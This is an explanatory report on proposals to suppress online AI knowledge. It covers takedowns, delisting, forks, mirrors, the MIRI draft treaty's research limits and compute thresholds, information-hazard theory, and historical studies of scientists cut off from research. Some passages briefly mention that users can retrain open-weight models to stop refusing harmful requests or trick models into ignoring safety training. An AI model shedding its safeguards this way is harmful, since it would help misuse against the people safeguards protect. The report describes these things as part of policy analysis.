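# Proposals to suppress online information about AI: the reasons for them and the obstacles

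## What AI information is public and how it can be suppressed

Researchers and companies publish much of the technical knowledge behind artificial intelligence (AI) online. Anyone can read papers that explain how modern systems work, take a free course in building them, copy the code and, for many systems, download the finished model. Some governments, and some people who fear what AI may do, want part of this material out of public view.

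Suppression here means any measure that removes information from public view or makes it harder to find, from a criminal ban to a lower place in search results. Proposals to suppress AI information vary widely in scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would ban publishing or teaching research that hastens superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted the treaty. Other proposals are far narrower, such as requests that search engines stop returning guides to sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people.

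### Papers, courses, code and weights

New ideas in AI usually reach the public as research papers. A paper describes a method and the experiments behind it, and a specialist can often rebuild the method from the description, although authors tend to leave out details, such as the exact data and training settings, that take time to recover. A short paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Most AI papers appear first on open servers such as arXiv, before a journal or conference has reviewed them.

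Tutorials and courses contain little that is new. They turn methods that specialists already know into exercises that a beginner can follow, as Andrew Ng's widely taken online course does for machine learning. Students gain skill from them, but the same lesson is available in many textbooks, lecture videos and blog posts, so removing any single version would do little to hinder a learner.

A code repository stores a project's code, usually with a record of every change. Working code lets a reader run a method without fully understanding it. The reader still needs the data and the computing power, and computing power is the expensive part for the largest systems.

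Access to a model's weights removes most of that expense. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make an AI model work, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, users can inspect and modify such a model and run it on their own machines, whereas users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers and have limited control over it. Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user, and a user with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

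Downloading a trained model avoids the large amount of computation needed to train it. Computer scientists measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Sixteen chips would therefore need about ten years to train the model, while one chip is enough to run it.

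### Author, law and host

Unlike later measures, withholding a piece of work takes effect before any outside copy exists. AI companies already withhold a good deal. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI left out the model's size, design and training data, giving both competition and safety as reasons. But another group may still find a withheld method on its own. Authors also quickly lose much of their control over a paper once it is published. They can mark an arXiv paper as withdrawn, for instance, but the server keeps the earlier versions online.

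A law can forbid publication in advance or punish it afterwards. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their treaty, lets government agencies prohibit patent applicants from disclosing, publishing or even using their inventions. Such an order works because the agency knows who the inventor is. Anonymous uploaders and foreign universities are much harder to reach, which is one reason governments often turn to the companies that store material or help people find it.

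The host, the company whose servers store the material, can remove a page, video or repository because it breaks the host's rules, because a court orders its removal, or because someone sends a takedown notice. In the United States, such notices are usually copyright notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A host that removes the material promptly avoids liability for the infringement, so it has good reason to comply before checking whether the claim is valid.

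Copyright is poorly suited to suppressing knowledge, though, because it protects the text of a program but not the underlying method. A programmer can write new code that does the same thing without copying a line, which is called a clean-room rewrite. Some indirect evidence suggests that such rewrites are becoming more common. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the code host GitHub's annual report, more than 130,000 new public repositories mentioned interoperability or reverse engineering in 2026, up from about 30,000 in 2025. Many of these are probably ordinary compatibility projects, so the count is at best a rough measure of rewriting.

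Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, is the most important host for model weights. Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it would remain open to models "from every model builder". Whoever owns the site, a government that wants a model taken down has one obvious company to approach, though that company may not hold the only copy.

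### Search engines and network blocks

A search engine does not control the pages it lists, because it works from copies of them. Programs called crawlers fetch pages from the web and follow their links to further pages. The engine uses the fetched copies to build an index, which records the pages on which each word appears, like the index of a book. When someone types a query, the engine finds candidate pages in the index and ranks them by many signals, including how closely the text matches the query and how many other sites link to the page. All of this happens on the search company's machines, while the original page stays on its publisher's server.

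Delisting removes a page from search results. The search company either deletes the page's address from its index or filters it out of the results, sometimes only for users in one country or for certain queries. Demotion keeps the page in the results but ranks it lower. Few people look past the first screen of results, so dropping a page thirty places can hide it almost as well as delisting it.

The page remains online in both cases. People can still reach it through its address, a link on a forum, or another search engine. GitHub and Hugging Face also have their own search boxes, which a delisting by Google does not affect. Search companies usually delist individual addresses, so if a publisher moves the same text to a new address, it may return to the results after the next crawl.

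Delisting adds friction, the extra time or effort needed to reach information that is still available somewhere. This friction affects some people more than others. A teenager who types an idle question into a search box may never see the guide, while a member of a forum whose users trade links will hardly notice the change.

Internet providers can go further and block a site, either by refusing to translate its name into the numerical address that computers use or by dropping traffic to that address. This is imprecise because nearly all large sites now encrypt their traffic, so a provider can generally see which site a customer visits but not which page. To block a single repository on GitHub, it would have to block all of GitHub, including software that businesses in the country depend on. Customers can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic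 through a server elsewhere. When Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, developers there turned to a site that copied its contents and to a domestic alternative, ModelScope.

### Forks, mirrors and derivatives

Developers routinely copy public code, long before anyone tries to suppress it. A GitHub user who wants to change the code in a public repository can click a button to create a fork, a copy under the user's own account that GitHub links to the original. Other users download the repository, normally with its full history, and any of them can upload that copy to another host as a mirror. Popular AI libraries have tens of thousands of forks. Nobody knows how many mirrors and downloaded copies exist, because nothing links them to the original.

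This structure limits the effect of a removal. If the researcher deletes the public repository, the forks stay up, and GitHub makes one of them the new parent repository. When a copyright owner sends a takedown notice, GitHub removes the forks only if the notice identifies them or alleges that all or most of them infringe too. Mirrors on other hosts require separate notices, and some of those hosts are in countries where a DMCA notice has no force. Archives also collect public code. In 2020, GitHub stored a snapshot of active public repositories on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard.

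Weights multiply somewhat differently, because users alter them before sharing them again. Some retrain a model for a narrower task. Others quantize it, rounding the numbers so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day over the first seven months of the year, or around 40,000 in total.

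A quantized version of a model can do nearly everything the original can, so a takedown fails if even one survives. Many other derivatives are small add-on files that don't work without the original weights. If Qwen were removed from Hugging Face, the number of working copies left on the site would therefore be well below 151,448. The number elsewhere is unknown.

In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. Business Standard reports that the signatories conceded that developers have less control over weights after release, but argued for targeted safeguards instead.

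### How many people use the material

The number of people a restriction would affect depends on which part of the field it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only some hundreds of people are critical to progress at the frontier. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The number with at least basic technical knowledge of AI is far less certain, somewhere in the millions or tens of millions.

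User counts from the main hosts suggest that the high end of that range is more realistic. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Huang reported more than 18 million users, over 3 million models and more than 200,000 companies by September 2026. These counts may overstate the number of competent people, because some users open several accounts, some never return, and both companies have an interest in large numbers. However, much of the material can be read without an account, so the counts also exclude some readers.

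GitHub is larger still, though most of it has nothing to do with AI. It had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects in October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), and more than 225 million developers a year later, according to @IT. GitHub's 2025 *Octoverse* report classed 63% of repositories as public, which implies roughly 400 million. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford University's AI Index as counting more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020.

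### Aims and targets

Some people who favour suppression want to slow AI progress as a whole. Others want to keep tools from criminals or knowledge from rival states. These aims call for suppressing different material, and arguing about "AI information" as if it were one thing causes a good deal of confusion.

New frontier research is the natural target for anyone who wants to slow AI progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, but not work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments worried about rivals also focus on the frontier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration announced its withdrawal that May. The rule exempted weights that were already public, since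 a file on an open website is available in every country. A government that suppresses online research to keep it from one foreign state has to keep it from everyone else too, including its own universities.

Instructions for a specific crime are a much smaller body of material. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general wrote to search companies about content that helps people make sexual deepfakes. Earlier that year, the British government announced plans to make it an offence to possess manuals that teach people to use AI for child sexual abuse. Neither measure was meant to affect how fast AI develops.

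Neither the MIRI draft nor the measures against deepfake guides and abuse manuals cover general AI knowledge, the kind taught in any introductory course. A ban on teaching it would affect all of the millions of people who already use these sites, whereas a ban on new frontier research directly binds only some thousands of specialists.

These categories are hard to keep separate. Frontier research becomes general knowledge within a few years, as the transformer did, and the body that would administer the MIRI treaty could change which research is restricted as conditions change. Crime instructions can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary teaching. The steps for training an image model on twenty photographs of one person are the same whether the person is the user, who wants a flattering portrait, or a classmate who has not consented. Because the technical content will often be identical,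 a rule against abusive guides has to depend on the purpose that the author states or plainly intends.

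## The theoretical case for restricting AI knowledge, and the replies

The case for restricting AI knowledge starts from the observation that true information can do harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways this happens. He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He did not estimate how common or serious the harms are, and he thought that even after accounting for them, society might still invest too little in knowledge.

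Several of Bostrom's categories fit AI material well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Model weights are the nearest equivalent in AI, because they can be used as they are. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can build on without the details. His example was using fission to make a bomb, and he added that merely showing that something is possible can help others repeat it. By that standard, a company that announces a striking result gives its rivals useful information even if it withholds the method.

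An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many possible methods, and anyone who points out the most effective ones saves that person a long search. Delisting or demoting a guide in search results addresses this hazard, so it can be useful even if the guide stays online.

Suppression can also draw attention to an idea. An adversary who notices the attempt to hide it may conclude that it is valuable and study it harder. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. People now call this the Streisand effect. A public ban on a named paper would probably draw more attention than a quiet change to a search ranking, but the quiet change is also harder to challenge.

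Society can respond to a hazard without suppressing anything, for instance by investing less in the research that produces it. Bostrom gave the example of a country that is far ahead of its rivals in military technology but can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons. Inventing faster gains the country little, because rivals soon copy each advance and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Someone who thinks AI discoveries leak in the same way has a reason to prevent the research itself, since hiding the results would achieve little.

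Bostrom was also wary of the people who would run a system of secrecy. Restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's view that many insiders owe most of their power to their access to secrets. He ended without choosing between selective restriction and a firm commitment to free inquiry. One argument he saw for such a commitment was that making exceptions when convenient could weaken fragile norms of honest inquiry.

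### Whether safety researchers should publish

Tamsin Leake, who researches alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), took the idea much further in 2024. Leake argued that nearly all AI research, including safety research, is potentially dangerous to share, and that alignment researchers should discuss it only in private with people they trust.

She claimed that building some kind of superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, and that the people attempting the easier task are more numerous and better funded. A new insight is therefore likely to help them more than it helps alignment researchers. Her example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. A company such as OpenAI could use a better understanding of its models to build stronger ones sooner. She also thought alignment researchers were more likely to have had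 the insight already, so they would learn less from its publication. On her argument, a paper that helps alignment can still do harm if it helps capabilities (the general power of AI systems) more.

Leake replied that publishing an already public idea can still do harm, because publicity is a matter of degree. If a ship has 85% sailed, she argued, nobody should push it to 87%. She added that a small effect does not excuse publication, because many small effects add up.

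Much of the harm would fall on safety research. Researchers who do not publish cannot build on one another's results or find one another's mistakes. Leake accepted that alignment would be harder without open communication, but thought the delay to capabilities was worth it because alignment needs more work that people have to do in sequence. She acknowledged that no infrastructure existed for sharing such research privately, and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves until it did.

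Because this norm would be voluntary, the people most likely to follow it are those who already share Leake's fears, and many of them work on safety. Companies racing to build stronger systems would keep using everything the rest of the field publishes. The norm might then slow alignment more than capabilities, the opposite of what she wanted. Still, her worry about safety research has some basis. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

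### Attackers and defenders

Deliberate misuse calls for a similar comparison between the people who would use a piece of research to attack and those who would use it to defend. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for this comparison.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A highly skilled group may discover a method without help, while an unskilled one may not understand the paper. Publication therefore gives the most help to groups between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps users with less skill, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and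 model weights help people who cannot afford the training run.

Knowledge helps defenders only if they can obtain and apply it, a workable defence exists, someone looks for that defence, and the people at risk adopt it at a bearable cost. Software usually meets these conditions. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, which is a large part of why security researchers favour disclosure. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help it build better bunkers.

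Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse resembles a flaw in locks more than a flaw in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice. Automatic detection is a partial answer at best. A company might have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms, and attackers can use a public detector to improve their fakes. When the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, at least until the team retrained the detector on many of them.

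Large technology companies would often have to build the defences, and they are the defenders most likely to discover the relevant methods on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research.

They base that verdict on a handful of examples and call their analysis preliminary. They also consider only security, setting aside the economic and scientific benefits of publication, which they say could outweigh a loss of security. The framework is more useful than the verdict because its conclusions depend on the material being published. For example, a detailed guide to making sexual deepfakes of a classmate offers victims almost no defence, while a paper on how to trick a model into ignoring its safety training may help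 the developer repair the model.

The framework is harder to apply to superintelligence, where the main fear is that a developer loses control of a system without meaning any harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest replacing the attacker with a negligent user. The defence can then include repairing the technology, so publishing a flaw may do more good than it would if the threat were a criminal. But publishing helps in this way only if someone can repair the flaw before a dangerous system exists, and people who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that.

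### The draft agreement's limits on research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most complete plan for restricting AI research by law. A coalition led by the United States and China would first limit computation. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

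Article VIII then restricts research into methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over scattered computers or evade the FLOP limits, and better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international body would classify this Restricted Research as either Controlled Research, which could continue under monitoring, or Banned Research. States would have to prevent Banned Research and could not help anyone do it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, "teaching, publishing" or arranging collaboration.

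The article exempts research on specific applications and encourages it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader. It restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that made them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft still allows restrictions on other kinds of AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

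Article IX deals with enforcement. Each state would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them where the limits lie and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the international body could monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier version would also have allowed monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues suggest that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

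Scher and colleagues expect the law to work largely because most researchers want to obey it and keep their jobs. A government could therefore start by restricting publication and funding of dangerous work, which would put that work outside the norms of the profession. This is plausible for large projects, which need hundreds of willing staff and a great many chips. It is less plausible for a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that such groups would be hard to detect.

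The draft leaves its effect on published research unclear. Article VIII restricts "improvements", which suggests new work, but the international body could change the definition, and the text does not specify whether a university could keep teaching a published method that the body later banned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of existing know-how makes a ban harder. Articles VIII and IX do not require anyone to take down or delist old papers. The ban on "hosting" might cover a website that stores a banned paper, though the one example in Scher and colleagues' commentary is about hosting chips.

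The line between general and specific research is just as uncertain. In 2017 the transformer's inventors presented it mainly as a better way to translate text, and an exemption for specific applications might well have let it through. One reader of the draft suggested banning any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. One author called this and similar ideas a reasonable first pass, but admitted that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

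### How long the computing limits would last

Scher and colleagues describe restrictions on research as controversial and normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for making an exception. Algorithmic progress, or better methods that reach a given capability with less computation, steadily weakens any limit on computation. This progress also sometimes comes in jumps. And a different kind of AI might need so little computation that the limits would not affect it.

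Some arithmetic shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year. A model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today will need 10<sup>24</sup>/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. It falls to the unmonitored level of 10<sup>22</sup> when *r*<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, which gives

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*r*).

Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that *r* was about 3. At that rate, a capability that the draft bans today would fall below the monitoring threshold after 4.2 years. If *r* were 6, it would take 2.6 years.

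More recent models suggest even faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of capabilities, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median line gives *r* = 16. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, gives about 60. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

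The table shows what these rates imply for the threshold. Its last column gives the time until one H100 chip can do what sixteen can do today.

| Annual factor *r* | Source of the rate | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> becomes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Years until one chip replaces sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (√3) | Half the historical rate | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Illustration | 2.6 | 1.5 |
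| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The ends of the 80% interval correspond to 6.6 years and about ten months, a range too wide to support a precise timetable. The higher figures may also be overestimates. Developers increasingly tune models to perform well on tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model can score better without being more capable. Some of the gain may come from models that use more computation on each answer, which makes them less expensive to train but more expensive to use.

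The figures measure what MIRI calls catch-up progress, the falling cost of matching a capability that someone has already reached. That is the right measure for the threshold, but some of this progress probably depends on stronger models, because developers often train small models on the answers of large ones. If nobody could train new large models, this source of progress might shrink.

The first capabilities to escape monitoring would also not be especially frightening. Anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 50,000 times the monitoring threshold. If the formula holds over that range, the computation needed to train such models would fall below the threshold after 9.8 years at *r* = 3, or 3.6 years at *r* = 20. Scher and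 colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need.

The authorities could lower the thresholds as methods improve, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of chips. At *r* = 3 they would need to track single H100s after two and a half years, and ordinary home computers some time later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their best argument for restricting research, because without restrictions the agreement would either expire or become much more intrusive.

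Slower progress makes the limits last longer. Halving the rate means one year's improvement takes two years, so *r* falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7, and the limits last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. Even an imperfect ban can therefore be useful. But the time gained depends on the starting rate. At *r* = 20, the same halving extends the limits from 1.5 years to 3.1.

A sudden algorithmic advance would undo part of the gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size, made on the day the agreement took effect, would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. A research ban might prevent the invention or only keep it from spreading, but inspectors would have little warning if the ban failed.

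People could also secretly train models above the legal threshold. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, can complete a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP run in about a week. In two years they could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run, which would be illegal but hard to notice. Algorithmic progress would let the same chips train a stronger model in that time, so it would help people who break the rules as well as those who follow them.

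### What the delay would cost safety research

More time is useful only if people learn how to build safe systems in the meantime. For this reason, some researchers who want AI slowed oppose a broad research ban. They argue that alignment needs experiments on capable models, a lot of computation and perhaps help from AI research assistants. They think several years with all three could achieve more than decades with weak models. They would let development continue slowly, but require developers to show at each stage that they can control the system.

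Supporters of the draft put more weight on gaining time. Scher and colleagues argue that early AI research assistants might not be trustworthy or capable enough to solve the hard problems, while more capable ones would create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Safety researchers could also ask the international body for an exemption, which might work for a well-defined experiment with government backing. But exemptions would be a poor substitute for open publication if useful ideas come from students or outsiders whom nobody would have thought to exempt.

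The disagreement is mostly about how well researchers can control systems somewhat stronger than today's. If they can do so reliably, a ban gives up valuable experiments for little gain in safety, but if they can't, some of those experiments are themselves dangerous.

### Limits on publication alone

A government could restrict what people publish and leave the research itself legal. Gladstone AI, a small US company, proposed something like this in an action plan that it wrote under a State Department contract and released in March 2024. It urged the authorities to consider outlawing the open release of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. The plan expressed the company's views and did not commit the department to anything.

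PauseAI is a campaign group that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. In addition to controls on training, it suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of algorithms that make training far more efficient, such as the transformer.

Controls on training matter here because a publication ban limits only one input to progress. Suppose developers increase the computation they use by a factor of four each year while their algorithms improve by a factor of three. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in computation, so a hundredfold increase takes about 1.9 years. If a publication ban halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the same increase would take 2.4 years, a delay of about six months. If computation were held fixed, the ban would add more than four years.

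Publication bans would probably not halve the rate in any case. Companies could keep improving their methods in private, and the largest employ enough researchers to make many discoveries without outside help. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to ban the research as well as its publication, but that would require far more intrusive enforcement.

Releasing a model's weights raises a different issue, because the file does little to improve anyone's methods. The usual objection to a ban is that a new model may add little to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the risk a release adds, compared with closed models and older technology, its marginal risk. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them has a low marginal risk, however alarming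 its answers look in isolation.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia University, sets out their method in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then examines the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the additional risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For a sexual deepfake guide, for instance, the analyst would have to check how many similar guides and ready-made apps a teenager could find without it.

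Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to assess it for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. The lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low, and it leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. People tend to answer that question according to how bad they think the worst outcome would be.

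A comparison made on release day can also miss later risks. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and if people can trick a model into misbehaving, stronger reasoning makes it more useful to them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for both points and recommends defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

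A deeper problem with judging each release by what is already available is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small steps can each pass the test while their total effect is large. Shevlane and Dafoe object to a similar argument, that publication does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

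A marginal comparison is appropriate for judging one author's decision, and it correctly shows that an author who deletes a beginner's tutorial achieves almost nothing. A government considering a rule for all frontier laboratories needs to compare a world with the rule to a world without it, because the marginal effect of one paper is little help in estimating the effect of the rule.

### Who would keep the knowledge

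Information hidden from the public usually remains available to somebody. If a government forbade companies to publish their methods but let them continue their research, the leading companies would know much more than universities, smaller firms and probably the government. Kapoor and colleagues list a wider distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of open models, along with competition, innovation and transparency. Similarly, Shevlane and Dafoe note that published research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing and hold them to account.

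This objection is strongest against measures like Gladstone's and PauseAI's if a government adopted them without controls on private research. Under the draft agreement, companies would also have to stop the banned work. But the international body would then accumulate knowledge, because it would receive reports of accidental discoveries and have access to all Controlled Research. The United States and China would receive everything the body learned. Kantrowitz's warning about insiders applies to inspectors as much as to companies.

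Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers they propose, but answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of one to ten people at a private company. This argument supports their agreement only if superintelligence is a real prospect within the next few decades and the agreement has a reasonable chance of preventing it. Someone who doubts either has much less reason to accept the risk of abuse, a risk that would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

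## Historical and field studies of cutting off knowledge

Any estimate of how long a research ban would delay AI assumes that researchers work more slowly when they cannot read one another's results. Nobody has tested this on AI, but wars and governments have cut off other groups of scientists, inventors and internet users from information, often abruptly. Economists and political scientists treat these events as natural experiments, in which a change outside their control affects some people and not others, so the two groups can be compared. Some also tracked what people did after losing access, including whether they found another way to the material.

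### Scientists without foreign journals

The First World War split the leading scientific countries into the Allies, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. Scientists on the two sides stopped meeting and received each other's journals late, and after the war the Allies organised a boycott of their former enemies that lasted until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to estimate how much scientists depend on the newest research from abroad.

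Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue with the date it arrived, so the delays can be measured directly. Before the war, the German *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses from 1915 to 1918, compared with 443 from 1900 to 1914. Most of the congresses that resumed in the first years of peace excluded Germans.

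Scientists soon cited recent work from the enemy camp much less often. Its share of citations, relative to the share for research from home, fell by about 85%. Scientists may have resented the enemy or simply not known about the work, so Iaria and colleagues also looked at citations to papers from before 1914, which scientists on both sides had already had a chance to read. Those citations did not fall, so scientists apparently kept citing enemy papers they knew about.

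To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on foreign research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups were in the same country during the war, but the biochemists lost access to far more of the research they relied on. Estimates based on 8,734 university scientists imply that a group like the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals after 1914, compared with a group like the biologists. Italian physicists relied on foreign work more than almost any other group, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field whose citations to leading research were all domestic.

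Most of the damage came from losing access to a small number of papers. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of enemy research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. They also did less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The gap remained in 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

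Few of the scientists cut off from the other camp's journals seem to have found another way to get the research. Swiss, Dutch and Swedish scientists cited work from both camps throughout, so the journals were reaching neutral countries, but whatever passed through those countries to the other side did not make up for the loss.

War disrupts research in many other ways. The main result survives when Iaria and colleagues account for combat, deaths and differences between fields, or leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. But scientists lost conferences, visits and journals at the same time, and the study cannot separate the effects of these losses. It also shows only that some fields fell behind others, not how much less the world discovered. Scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries seem to have lost output too, about half as much on the central estimate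 as those who relied on enemy research. That loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but in the main estimate it is not clearly smaller than the other group's either. Journals from friendly countries also arrived late during the war, so the loss may reflect lost access or other wartime disruption.

A century later, in 2014, the Chinese government blocked Google, and inventors in China lost a means of finding research, though the research itself stayed available. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared patents by these inventors with similar patents from nearby regions where Google still worked. After the block, inventors in China drew less on ideas from technologies far from their own. The decline was smaller for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask a colleague instead, and larger in fields close to basic science.

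In a summary of the paper, Zheng and Wang note that some people had expected no effect on research, because scientists could still reach technical literature through specialist websites and databases. Someone who knows which paper to look for can fetch it from a database, but a general search engine is more useful to someone who doesn't know the paper exists. The result is therefore closer to what delisting AI research would do than the wartime evidence is. But it measures where inventors looked, which is only loosely connected to how much they invented or how good their inventions were. Anything else that changed for Chinese inventors after 2014 could also have affected the comparison. Google had already withdrawn some services from mainland China in 2010, so some heavy users had probably moved to other tools before the full block.

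### What secrecy orders protected and what they cost

During the Second World War the United States came much closer to banning publication. A July 1940 law let the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret for as long as officials thought necessary, with no right of appeal. Congress soon added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 it lifted nearly all of them at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system on a smaller scale.

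Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and public patents would be misleading. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) therefore used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention filed in 1940 stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared each secret patent with public ones from the same year and technical class, then looked at how the difference changed as the secrecy period got shorter.

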